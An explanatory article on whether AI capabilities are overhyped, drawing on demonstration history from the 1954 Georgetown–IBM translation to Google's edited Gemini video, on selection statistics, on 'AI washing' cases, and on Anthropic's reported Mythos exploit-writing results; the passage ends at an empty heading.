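# Are AI capabilities overhyped? What demonstrations, benchmarks and internal evidence show

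## What the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and their makers say they have abilities that most people once thought only humans had. Critics say much of this is hype from people who choose what the public sees and profit when it is impressed. Defenders point to the exams these systems pass and the mathematical problems they solve.

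On 25 March 2025, the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, hosted a debate between prominent figures from each side, which its *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argued that language models do not really understand. In 2021, she and her coauthors had made famous the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together by probability without regard to their meaning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI took the other side. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper on which he was lead author, presented OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of a machine with general intelligence.

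Bender argued that people using language draw on the situation and on cues from the speaker, whereas a language model trains only on the form of words. In her view, when a chatbot's output makes sense, it is because the reader supplies the meaning. She said that understanding in such a system is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody may hide data that would help verify it. Unless outsiders can search the training text, they cannot tell whether an answer that looks like reasoning closely follows something in it.

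Bubeck, of OpenAI, said that test scores track progress, which had been remarkable, but do not show understanding. He said people can judge understanding only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it goes, and that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He suggested they ask whether a chatbot has helped them understand more, rather than whether the chatbot understood. When the moderator brought up ARC, a test its promoters present as a measure of general intelligence, Bender objected that any such test covers only a selection, with a "whole wide world" outside it. Bubeck agreed to some extent.

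Bubeck and Bender were closer on test scores than the billing suggested, but they disagreed about what should replace them. Bubeck's proposal is open to an objection that Bender has pressed for years. If people imagine a mind behind any fluent text, an afternoon of probing is a poor way to detect one. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells the story of ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly used simple rules to turn a user's statements back into questions. Its creator expected anyone who saw the rules to lose the illusion, and was shocked when his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender's proposal is also incomplete, because open data would let outsiders check for copying but wouldn't settle what understanding is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a framework in which the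 same machine can have understanding if understanding is an ability, because it behaves well and passes tests, but lack it if understanding requires the right internal representations.

### Four complaints in one word

Most people who call AI overhyped are not thinking about the definition of understanding. They may mean any of these:

- Public demonstrations are unrepresentative, because the people who arrange them show the successes and leave out the failures.
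- Financial interest inflates what companies say about their products.
- Test scores do not measure the ability that the test is named after.
- Good performance does not show that the system works in the way people imagine, by reasoning, say, or by understanding.

These often go together, but they don't have to. In slides for a World Bank conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses the example of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. He says AI can pass the exam, but a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions all day.

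A law professor with nothing to sell might have a model write fifty exam essays and read out only the best one. The audience would get a false picture of the typical essay, even if the exam is a good test of a lawyer and the model worked through the question much as a student would. A company might instead publish all fifty essays, most of them mediocre, and tell law firms that they can dismiss their junior staff. The record would be complete and the exam might be a good one, but the sales pitch would be wrong. A university laboratory might report every answer from a model that passes by the same steps a good student would take. For Narayanan's reason, the pass would still be weak evidence that the model can advise a client. Finally, a model might do the ordinary work of a law office reliably for years by matching each new case against an enormous store of old ones. Even if nobody exaggerated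 what it does, it would be wrong to infer that it thinks like a lawyer.

The law-office model would be overhyped if described as a mind, but not if described as a product. "Overhyped" therefore means nothing until one says which claim about AI is supposed to be exaggerated. "This program found a proof", "AI will replace most lawyers" and "chatbots understand what they read" are different claims, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

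A capability is what a system can do reliably over a stated range of tasks and conditions, as opposed to what it did once. A mechanism is the internal process that produces the system's output. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, divides sceptics' arguments along the same lines. Some sceptics argue that the humanlike behaviour is not robust and fails to carry over to new cases, which counts against the capability. Others accept the behaviour but explain its cause differently, which bears on the mechanism. The paper considers both kinds of argument powerful but not conclusive against the view that the models have full-blown minds.

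### How a language model produces text

Several of these complaints depend on how language models work. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common program splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that update each one with information from the text before it. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The model then uses the result to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

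Training sets the model's parameters. The model is given a stretch of real text, much of it from the internet, and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then checks these against the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. If *p* was 1 per cent, the penalty is about 4.6, and if it was 50 per cent, about 0.7. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. Any ability the finished model has with them comes from parameter settings that happened to lower the penalty. Its builders can therefore read every parameter and still not know how the model reaches a given answer, which computer scientists call the black-box problem.

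A model fresh from this stage continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on people's ratings of which outputs they prefer. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Keller and Eisenmann report that the chain of thought improves results on tasks of logic and relational reasoning. The model produces it one token after another, like the rest of its output, so it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers have to check that by other means.

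To generate a reply, the software picks one token, usually at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This randomness is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers. If a model gives 60 per cent to "good", 30 to "dull" and 10 to "long" after "The novel is", about three replies in ten will begin by calling the novel dull and continue from there. Developers can reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving it from its normal value squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, so 60, 30 and 10 become roughly 78, 20 and 2.

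A single answer is therefore only one of many the model could have produced, which is why the complaint about demonstrations has force. If a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in ten, twenty independent attempts will yield at least one solution about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone who shows only that solution is presenting a real result, but it doesn't establish that the model can solve the problem reliably.

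Most of the systems that people use or test combine a model with a harness, the software around it. The harness supplies tools such as a calculator or a web search, stores notes during a long task, and may run the model many times and keep the best result. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a score measures the model and harness together.

The scores mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They typically consist of standard questions, each with one correct answer, and let researchers compare one system with another. Keller and Eisenmann recount how an early relative of today's models came close to full marks on two tests of language understanding and question answering, SQuAD and GLUE, much sooner than researchers had expected. Harder tests replaced them, and newer models soon came close to full marks on those too.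 Keller and Eisenmann conclude that benchmarks show a step change in the ability to solve text problems whose answers a machine can check, but that what this reveals about the systems' cognitive nature remains highly disputed.

### Who holds what

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna present the most thorough rejection in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that names no coherent set of technologies and lets sellers profit from a supposed likeness to people. Bender makes the strongest part of the case, which is about method, in a footnote to her encyclopedia entry. She argues that claiming a model has some capability means extrapolating from a finite test, and that the extrapolation has no support without a theory of how the system does better than chance. Her opponents don't accept that believing in a capability requires explaining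 its mechanism.

Narayanan and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), make a different argument from Bender's, though readers often group the three together. They compare AI to electricity, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them as saying that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". They stress the gap between what a model can do and what it does dependably, so success on a test doesn't tell a buyer whether the product is useful. In February 2026 they and several colleagues proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called this strange and suggested that anyone whom the disappointment had nudged towards their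 view might not have understood it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus scrutinises individual claims, such as Bubeck's October 2025 post that GPT-5 had found solutions to unsolved problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many readers took this to mean new proofs, but the model had searched the literature and found solutions that mathematicians had already published. In *Erdosgate*, Marcus argued that people should have vetted so large a claim before believing it, and that many believed it because they wanted to. Bubeck deleted the post and said that readers had misunderstood him. He has since said, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, that OpenAI's models have produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing in journals. The earlier post is not evidence against this newer claim, which, even if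 right, does not excuse the post.

Bubeck's best argument is that a system that can produce long mathematical proofs must be able to find and repair its own errors, because a proof may need days or years of consistent reasoning and one mistake anywhere invalidates it. He thinks the models are moving from recombining known results to producing new ones, but he leaves open whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination with some reasoning added.

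In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that current models already have general intelligence. They reason that people infer intelligence in one another from behaviour and should apply the same standard to machines. They don't claim to know the mechanism. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, "We do not understand why we were successful".

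Some researchers take neither side. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that models trained only to predict the next token can solve problems whose answers they could not have memorised, but fail at tasks that people find trivial.

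## Public demonstrations and how they are chosen

The organisers of a demonstration choose what the audience sees. This isn't dishonest in itself, since nobody expects a company to present its failures at a product launch. A viewer who knows how the organisers chose can often correct for it, but viewers usually don't know. A 1954 translation demonstration is an exception, because its makers later published the rules, many of the dictionary entries and most of the sentences, so anyone can now work out how it succeeded.

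### Russian into English in 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters and officials a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed the translations. *701 Translator* (1954), IBM's press release, puts the number of sentences at more than sixty. Léon Dostert led the Georgetown team, Paul Garvin of Georgetown worked out the linguistics, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

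The machine had 250 dictionary entries, with separate entries for word stems and endings, and six rules. Each entry held one or two English equivalents and three codes. One code selected a rule, and the rule made the program check the codes on neighbouring entries. The result settled which equivalent to print and whether to move it in front of the word before. The historian Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reproduces the codes for a sentence that the newspapers liked, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The program worked through it like this:

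| Russian entry | English choices | What the program checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | next entry for code 221 (first choice) or 222 (second); finds 222 | angle |
| -a | of / blank | previous entry for code 23; absent, so first choice, moved in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | nothing | is determined |
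| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | next word for code 25; finds it on the ending of *dlyini* | the relation |
| -yem | by / blank | code 23; absent | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of / blank | code 23; absent | of length |
| dug-, -i | arc; of / blank | code 23; absent | of arc |
| k | to / for | next entry for 221 or 222; finds 221 | to |
| radyius- | radius | nothing | radius |
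| -u | to / blank | code 23; finds it on *k*, so second choice | nothing printed |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius", a translation that relied partly on real linguistics. The Russian for "of coal" is *uglya* and for "of angle" *ugla*, so the ending separates the two meanings, and the same step would work in other sentences. The program handled "the", a word Russian lacks, more arbitrarily. It printed "the" before "relation", which was followed by a word meaning "of something", but not before "magnitude", which was also followed by one, because the dictionary had no version of "magnitude" with an article. Other codes served only a single phrase. Hutchins shows in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that, for the sentence "Angle of site is determined by optical measurement", a complicated set of codes existed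 only to stop the machine from printing "place of target" instead of "site".

The sentences avoided much of what makes translation hard. All were statements, none contained a negative, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most concerned organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore". The program could have translated many more sentences of that type with a bigger dictionary. The linguists had written dictionary entries specially for about twenty others, on subjects including law, politics and military affairs. Newspapers preferred the sentences about law and politics to those about chemistry, and IBM's release had already singled out three of them. The public therefore judged the machine mainly by the results that would generalise least.

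The system's small size was public. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) reported the 250-word vocabulary on the front page of the *New York Times*, but also said there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. In the *Christian Science Monitor*, Kenny (1954) quoted Dostert calling the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.

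His forecast was much bolder. In IBM's release he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields and several languages. He thought scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules. Reporters disagreed about what would take three to five years. Ubell (1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, and Newsweek (1954) said it was machines that could read printed Russian without punched cards. Plumb said it was a purpose-built translating computer and the completion of the linguists' share of the work.

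Dostert wanted the display to bring in research money, and eventually it did. Georgetown had no official support until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation made a grant with money from the Central Intelligence Agency. By then, Soviet researchers who had read about the New York display had built their own translation system. Hutchins puts Georgetown's funding at about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million afterwards. The new Georgetown team spent a few months examining the 1954 coding and then abandoned it. They had more reason than anyone to build on the display, so their decision is strong evidence that it was a poor starting point for the larger problem.

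In 1964 the agencies funding this research set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to review it. A chapter of the committee's 1966 report, the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, put government spending at about $20 million over ten years, though Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is closer for American research on machine translation. Another chapter, the National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, printed recent output from four systems. Georgetown's system translated "guinea pigs" in a Russian article on space biology as "maritime piglets". The chapter also cited a study in which readers of an Air Force system's unedited translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension.

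ALPAC then invited readers to compare the recent samples with the 1954 system's sentences, which were in plainly better English, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins rightly objects that the comparison was unfair, since the 1954 machine could handle only sentences its makers had prepared it for. People in 1954 had taken the demonstration as a sample of what was coming, and twelve years later an expert committee used it as a standard that later work had failed to meet. The committee also had the reading tests, so its low opinion of machine translation didn't depend on this comparison. Substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, although Georgetown's had already ended in 1963. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose" and found only a few American projects left.

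In *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes an experiment, whose outcome the people running it do not know, from a display of virtuosity, which they have practised until they are confident it will work. One of his examples of a display is a 1984 public crash test in which Britain's electricity board drove a train into a flask for carrying nuclear waste. The flask survived, as the board had expected. IBM and Georgetown called their display an experiment, but they had already given the rules to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials had worked through them by hand and got the right translations, so little remained to discover on the day. The demonstration would have looked the same to the audience whether the method worked on most Russian sentences or only on the ones shown.

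### Choosing among attempts

People who watched the Georgetown–IBM demonstration mistook a narrow domain for a broad one. Demonstrations can also mislead when presenters show only selected attempts, stage what the audience sees, hide human work, or rely on the audience to supply the meaning. Selection is the easiest of these to measure.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. In its best-known sample, a person wrote the opening of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it. The continuation was fluent and included a scientist who names the herd, but it gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI reported that the story took ten tries. This wasn't quite cherry-picking, which means showing the successes among many attempts without saying how many there were.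 But staff had also chosen by hand which samples to publish, and OpenAI admitted in a footnote to "some meta-cherry-picking", while maintaining that the samples were "not too unrepresentative". It estimated that about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on highly technical ones.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and an 88 per cent chance in twenty. If a model succeeds only one time in a hundred, its owners still have a 95 per cent chance of getting a success they can show if they make 299 attempts.

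A viewer sees a clip of a model succeeding at a task and wants to know whether it came from a model that succeeds nine times in ten or one that succeeds once in ten. If the company made one attempt and would have shown it whatever happened, the better model is nine times as likely to have produced the success. If the company made fifty attempts and showed the best, the better model is practically certain to have succeeded at least once, and the worse one has a 99.5 per cent chance of having done so. The clip looks the same in both cases, but in the second it gives the viewer almost no information about which model produced it.

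Even a disclosed number of tries can be ambiguous. If OpenAI's staff stopped at the first good unicorn story, GPT-2 had failed nine times in a row. That would happen only about once in 500 times if half its attempts were good enough, so perhaps the topic was harder for GPT-2 than Brexit, or the staff wanted something better than "reasonable". Or perhaps they generated ten stories and picked their favourite, in which case several of the others may have been fine.

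To correct for selection, a viewer needs to know how many attempts there were and how many succeeded, by a standard the organisers set before looking at the results. The viewer also needs to know which other tasks the organisers tried and dropped, and what they changed between attempts. If someone who knows the right answer rewrites the question after every failure, they are supplying part of the answer. In May 2019, OpenAI gave outsiders much better evidence than a label by releasing about 250,000 GPT-2 samples for each combination of model size and sampling method, so that researchers could study the model's output in bulk.

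If a computer can check the answers, as it can check whether a program passes its tests, a customer can also run twenty attempts and keep one that works. The 88 per cent then fairly describes what the customer gets, provided the price covers all twenty attempts. If only a person who already knows the answer can recognise it, the customer gets the 10 per cent.

Visitors to a demonstration can also ask to try their own material. A group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left the Georgetown project, demonstrated a translation system at a conference in Teddington, England, in September 1961. The system produced excellent translations from *Pravda*, but the demonstrators refused every request to run it on other Russian texts. Hutchins concludes that there had clearly been deception.

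### Real outputs, wrong impressions

In December 2023 Google released a video of its new model, Gemini. A person draws, handles objects and talks, and Gemini appears to watch, listen and reply aloud immediately. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google's staff had given Gemini still images and typed prompts, not video or speech. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but it explained how it had made the video only in a separate blog post.

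In that post, *How it's Made*, Google creative director Chen (2023) set out many of the prompts. To get Gemini to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors, the staff showed it three photographs of a hand at once and typed "Hint: it's a game". For a trick with a ball and three cups, they gave it a notation for the ball's position and two worked examples before asking about a new swap. Chen adds that Gemini won't always get this right, and that it sometimes makes mistakes when two empty cups are swapped.

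The map game is the most misleading example. In the video, the person puts down a map and asks for an idea for a game, and Gemini appears to invent one in which it gives clues about a country and the person points to a guess. According to the BBC, staff had already typed in the rules, with examples of a right and a wrong guess. Gemini did then come up with clues and judge where the finger was pointing. Cutting a delay makes a product look more pleasant to use, but leaving out the typed rules leads the audience to credit Gemini with inventing the game, an ability it did not use.

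In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in a fair contest. The champions were trying to win and nobody had prepared the questions for the system, so IBM could have lost. That made the match closer to an experiment, in Collins's sense, than the 1954 translations were. IBM then marketed Watson as an adviser to cancer doctors, and people again took success in a narrow domain as evidence of ability in a broad one. A quiz clue has one short answer, which somebody has usually written down somewhere, whereas a treatment decision depends on an untidy medical record and on evidence about which specialists may disagree. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it, according to university auditors. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect"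 recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors had trained on invented patients.

Demonstrations of machines relied on hidden human work long before computers. Wolfgang von Kempelen's Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton first shown in 1770, beat opponents across Europe with the help of a strong player hidden in its cabinet. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled some of what the robots did. US prosecutors allege that the founder of Nate, a shopping app, passed off human workers as AI to investors. In such cases, the audience may correctly judge how good the performance is but wrongly credit it to the machine.

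Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA needed no concealment, and his secretary wanted to confide in it. The best-known version, which played a psychotherapist, searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply, swapping "you" and "me" where necessary. It turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". Weizenbaum explained that he picked a therapist because patients assume a psychiatrist's requests have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users assumed the same of ELIZA, although there was no purpose behind its replies.

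Publishing every transcript would not have solved this problem, because the transcripts were genuine. Asking questions that have right and wrong answers, and checking the model's answers, helps more. Many people probably enjoyed GPT-2's unicorn story without noticing that it gave the unicorns four horns.

### What one success proves

Google defended its video by saying the material was authentic. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) quotes Hsiao, who ran Google's chatbot, as telling a conference that the video was "completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were real too. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, made the same point and posted a recording in which he got similar results from images and typed prompts (The Decoder, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*, 2023).

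This defence has a good argument behind it. One real success proves that something is possible, and later failures can't change that. GPT-2 showed that a program trained to predict the next word could keep a story going for a page, whether it took one try or ten. A success like this is informative because chance alone would not produce a page of coherent English, whereas a random guess picks the right one of three cups a third of the time. For some claims, a single success is all that matters. A valid proof is valid however many attempts failed before it, so the Erdős announcement of October 2025 would have deserved the excitement if the proofs had been new.

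However, the success proves only that Gemini could do what it actually did. Vinyals's recording established that Gemini could answer typed questions about still images. The Decoder points out that people already knew OpenAI's GPT-4 could do this. The video appeared to show a model that could follow a live scene and join in. Even if Hsiao's statement is true of every prompt and response, it does not support that impression, because viewers did not see everything Gemini had received.

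A capability requires reliability, so showing that something is possible is not enough to establish one. Dostert confused the two in 1954, when he declared it "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. In one sense he was right, because his team had run a translation program on an actual computer, while earlier work on machine translation had been theoretical or had used simulations on paper and punched cards. But he also talked of several languages within five years, and his only evidence for that was sixty-odd sentences that his own team had chosen.

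Dostert and Google both previewed capabilities that later arrived. Computers now translate Russian well enough for most everyday purposes, and by the end of 2024 both Google and OpenAI offered live conversation about what a camera was showing. That doesn't make the displays better evidence, because viewers couldn't tell from them how long the wait would be. Someone who watched in 1954 and planned for three to five years would have waited decades, while someone who watched Google's video would have waited about one year.

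### Code that outsiders could read

Outsiders could check more of two programming demonstrations in 2026 because the developers published the code. In January, Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, announced that a large group of AI agents had built a web browser from scratch in about a week, with more than a million lines of code. Programmers who downloaded the code soon reported that it would not compile, meaning they couldn't turn it into a program that runs. They also found, from its list of outside libraries, that the browser used ready-made components for reading web pages, some of them from Servo, an existing browser engine written by people. After Cursor fixed the compilation problem, people who ran the browser saw recognisable web pages with obvious glitches.

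The agents had therefore produced a big program that partly worked, which few people would have expected a couple of years earlier. "From scratch" was an exaggeration, and the number of lines, which had attracted much of the attention, was weak evidence of the program's quality. If critics had seen only a screenshot, they could have complained about cherry-picking but could not have found any of this out.

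In July, Jarred Sumner used AI for much of the work of porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. A port is easier to judge than a new browser because it has to do what the old program did. Bun already had a large collection of tests, as well as users whose own software would break if its behaviour changed, and neither check was created for the demonstration. A program can still pass all its tests and fail in ways they don't cover. Reviewers of a port to Rust can also count how often the code uses the keyword "unsafe", which permits operations whose memory safety the compiler can't verify. A literal translation from Zig would tend to need it often, and heavier use reduces the benefit of moving to Rust.

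Sumner had also created Bun and knew it better than almost anyone. Anthropic, which sells AI models for programming, had bought Bun in December 2025. Even a port that passes every test is better evidence of what an expert can do with AI on his own program than of what someone unfamiliar with the code could do with the same AI.

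## Investment and the incentive to exaggerate

Anthropic gains when a project like the Bun port succeeds, because it sells the models that programmers use for such work. James Fodor makes a general argument about such interests in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many contributors worry about powerful AI. A major company spends billions of dollars on a new model and hopes the release will bring in billions more, so he concludes that readers should treat the release, including its technical documents, as advertising aimed at customers and investors. He mainly criticizes commentators who repeat the companies' claims with little analysis, and he does not say that everything the companies report is false.

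A financial motive to exaggerate doesn't show that a company's claims are untrue, though some people infer that it does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can do a certain job, and the company then announces that it can. If the company would have said so whether or not it was true, the chance is still 30 per cent. If the company would always announce a real success and would announce a false one 60 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 42 per cent. If fear of getting caught cuts that 60 per cent to 5 per cent, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The motive can make the announcement useless as evidence, but it can't push the chance below 30 per cent unless the company is somehow more likely to make the claim when it is false.

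A financial motive therefore justifies giving a claim less weight until someone independent has checked it, which is roughly Fodor's own view. How much less should depend on how easily outsiders could expose a false claim and how much exposure would harm the company.

Exaggeration also has causes other than money, and researchers with no financial stake can still overestimate their own work. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. He blames opportunism, but also vague core concepts and the worldviews of the people involved.

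### False claims to be using AI

Some companies have claimed to use AI that they didn't have, which regulators call "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, settled with two investment advisers. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", although it had no such system. It also found that Global Predictions, of San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

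The allegations against the shopping app Nate are much worse. Nate promised to complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap, and its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it worked "without human intervention". *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly entered the purchases by hand, while Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million. *The First Real Test* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026), citing the government's filings, adds that he claimed success rates of 93 to 97 per cent and gave investors' orders priority so that they would go smoothly.

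No court has ruled on these allegations. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger entered his plea that December and was released on a $250,000 bond. In June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference on 5 November. The firm also describes the case of Kubient, an advertising-technology company. The SEC alleged that its chief executive had invented results for AI software meant to detect fraudulent ad views. He pleaded guilty to related criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day.

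If the allegations about Nate are true, professional investors paid tens of millions of dollars for automation that barely existed. The same conclusion doesn't apply to the makers of language models, because their products are easier to test. Nate's customers saw only that the shoes had arrived and couldn't tell whether software or a person had filled in the form. Chatbot customers can submit their own work and read the response within seconds, which no call centre could fake for millions of people at once. They can't so easily check claims about how often a model succeeds, or about a model that the company hasn't released.

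Anthropic does face a lawsuit over its advertising, but the dispute is about how much subscribers can use Claude, not what Claude can do. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*, a federal judge has let two subscribers pursue claims that the phrase "5x or 20x more usage" misled them because weekly caps did not rise in proportion. Anthropic argues that reasonable customers would take the phrase to mean usage per session.

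### What an AI label is worth

The argument that companies have an incentive to exaggerate depends mostly on exaggeration bringing in money. Evidence from an earlier boom shows that a fashionable label can raise a company's share price. In 2001 the finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau published a study of 95 companies that had changed their names to internet-related ones, such as names ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74 per cent more than movements in the wider market would have predicted. The gain did not depend on how much of a company's business involved the internet.

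For AI the evidence is weaker. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, examined 2,830 European start-ups that were described as AI companies and found no sign that AI mattered to the product in about 40 per cent of them. It also reported that start-ups with the AI label raised between 15 and 50 per cent more in their funding rounds than other software companies. This doesn't show that the label attracted the extra money, because the AI companies may have differed in other ways that investors liked, such as having more technical founders. Outside databases, rather than the companies themselves, had sometimes applied the label.

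Both findings make it plausible that a label is worth money even when little justifies it. But they are weak evidence of how much a leading developer gains by overstating what a working model can do, because its investors are usually paying for more than a label and can ask to try the product.

### The claims for Claude Mythos Preview

Fodor's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with real results. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and described it as far better than earlier models at finding security flaws in software and at writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Anthropic did not release it to the public, and The Decoder reported that only about 50 companies had access.

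Fodor objects to a summary by the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Wiblin said that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn a bug it had found in the Firefox browser "into an effective way to accomplish something really bad" 1 per cent of the time, and that Mythos could do so 72 per cent of the time. Fodor says the test used an imitation of Firefox without critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that have since been fixed. He says full success fell to 4.4 per cent when Anthropic removed those two bugs.

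The system card, a document Anthropic published with the model, supports his claim. Opus 4.6 had earlier found 50 groups of crashes in Firefox 147. Anthropic gave these to Mythos and asked it to develop an exploit that would read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos made 250 attempts, five from each group. It attacked the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, without the sandbox meant to contain an intruder. Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, even when it had started from a different crash.

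Anthropic gives the success rates in charts. *Section 3*, an online guide to the system card, puts the full success rate at 72.4 per cent with all the bugs present and 4.4 per cent without the top two.

The 72 per cent is therefore closer to a success rate on one problem with two known solutions, attempted 250 times, rather than on 50 different problems. It still matters to anyone defending software that contains such bugs, since an attacker needs only one exploitable bug. But the 4.4 per cent is the better measure of how often Mythos could fully exploit the other bugs in the set.

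Fodor leaves out some results that favour Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available, and *Firefox 147*, another page of the online guide, puts the model's full success rate at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic also recorded partial successes, in which a model gained some control over the crash but couldn't run its own program. With these included, Mythos scored 84.0 per cent with the two bugs present and 85.2 per cent without them, while Opus scored 15.2 and 7.6 per cent. Mythos therefore did much better than its predecessor in both versions of the test. If Mythos's training data included the two bugs, as Fodor suggests it might have, prior knowledge might explain part of its lead when they were present, but not when they were removed.

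Anthropic had disclosed the missing defences, the two bugs and the second test, which were all that was needed to correct Wiblin's summary. The summary exaggerated the result because it reduced it to two percentages and presented them as applying to a browser with all its defences in place. This supports Fodor's complaint about credulous commentators more than it supports a charge that the company deceived people.

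### What outsiders found

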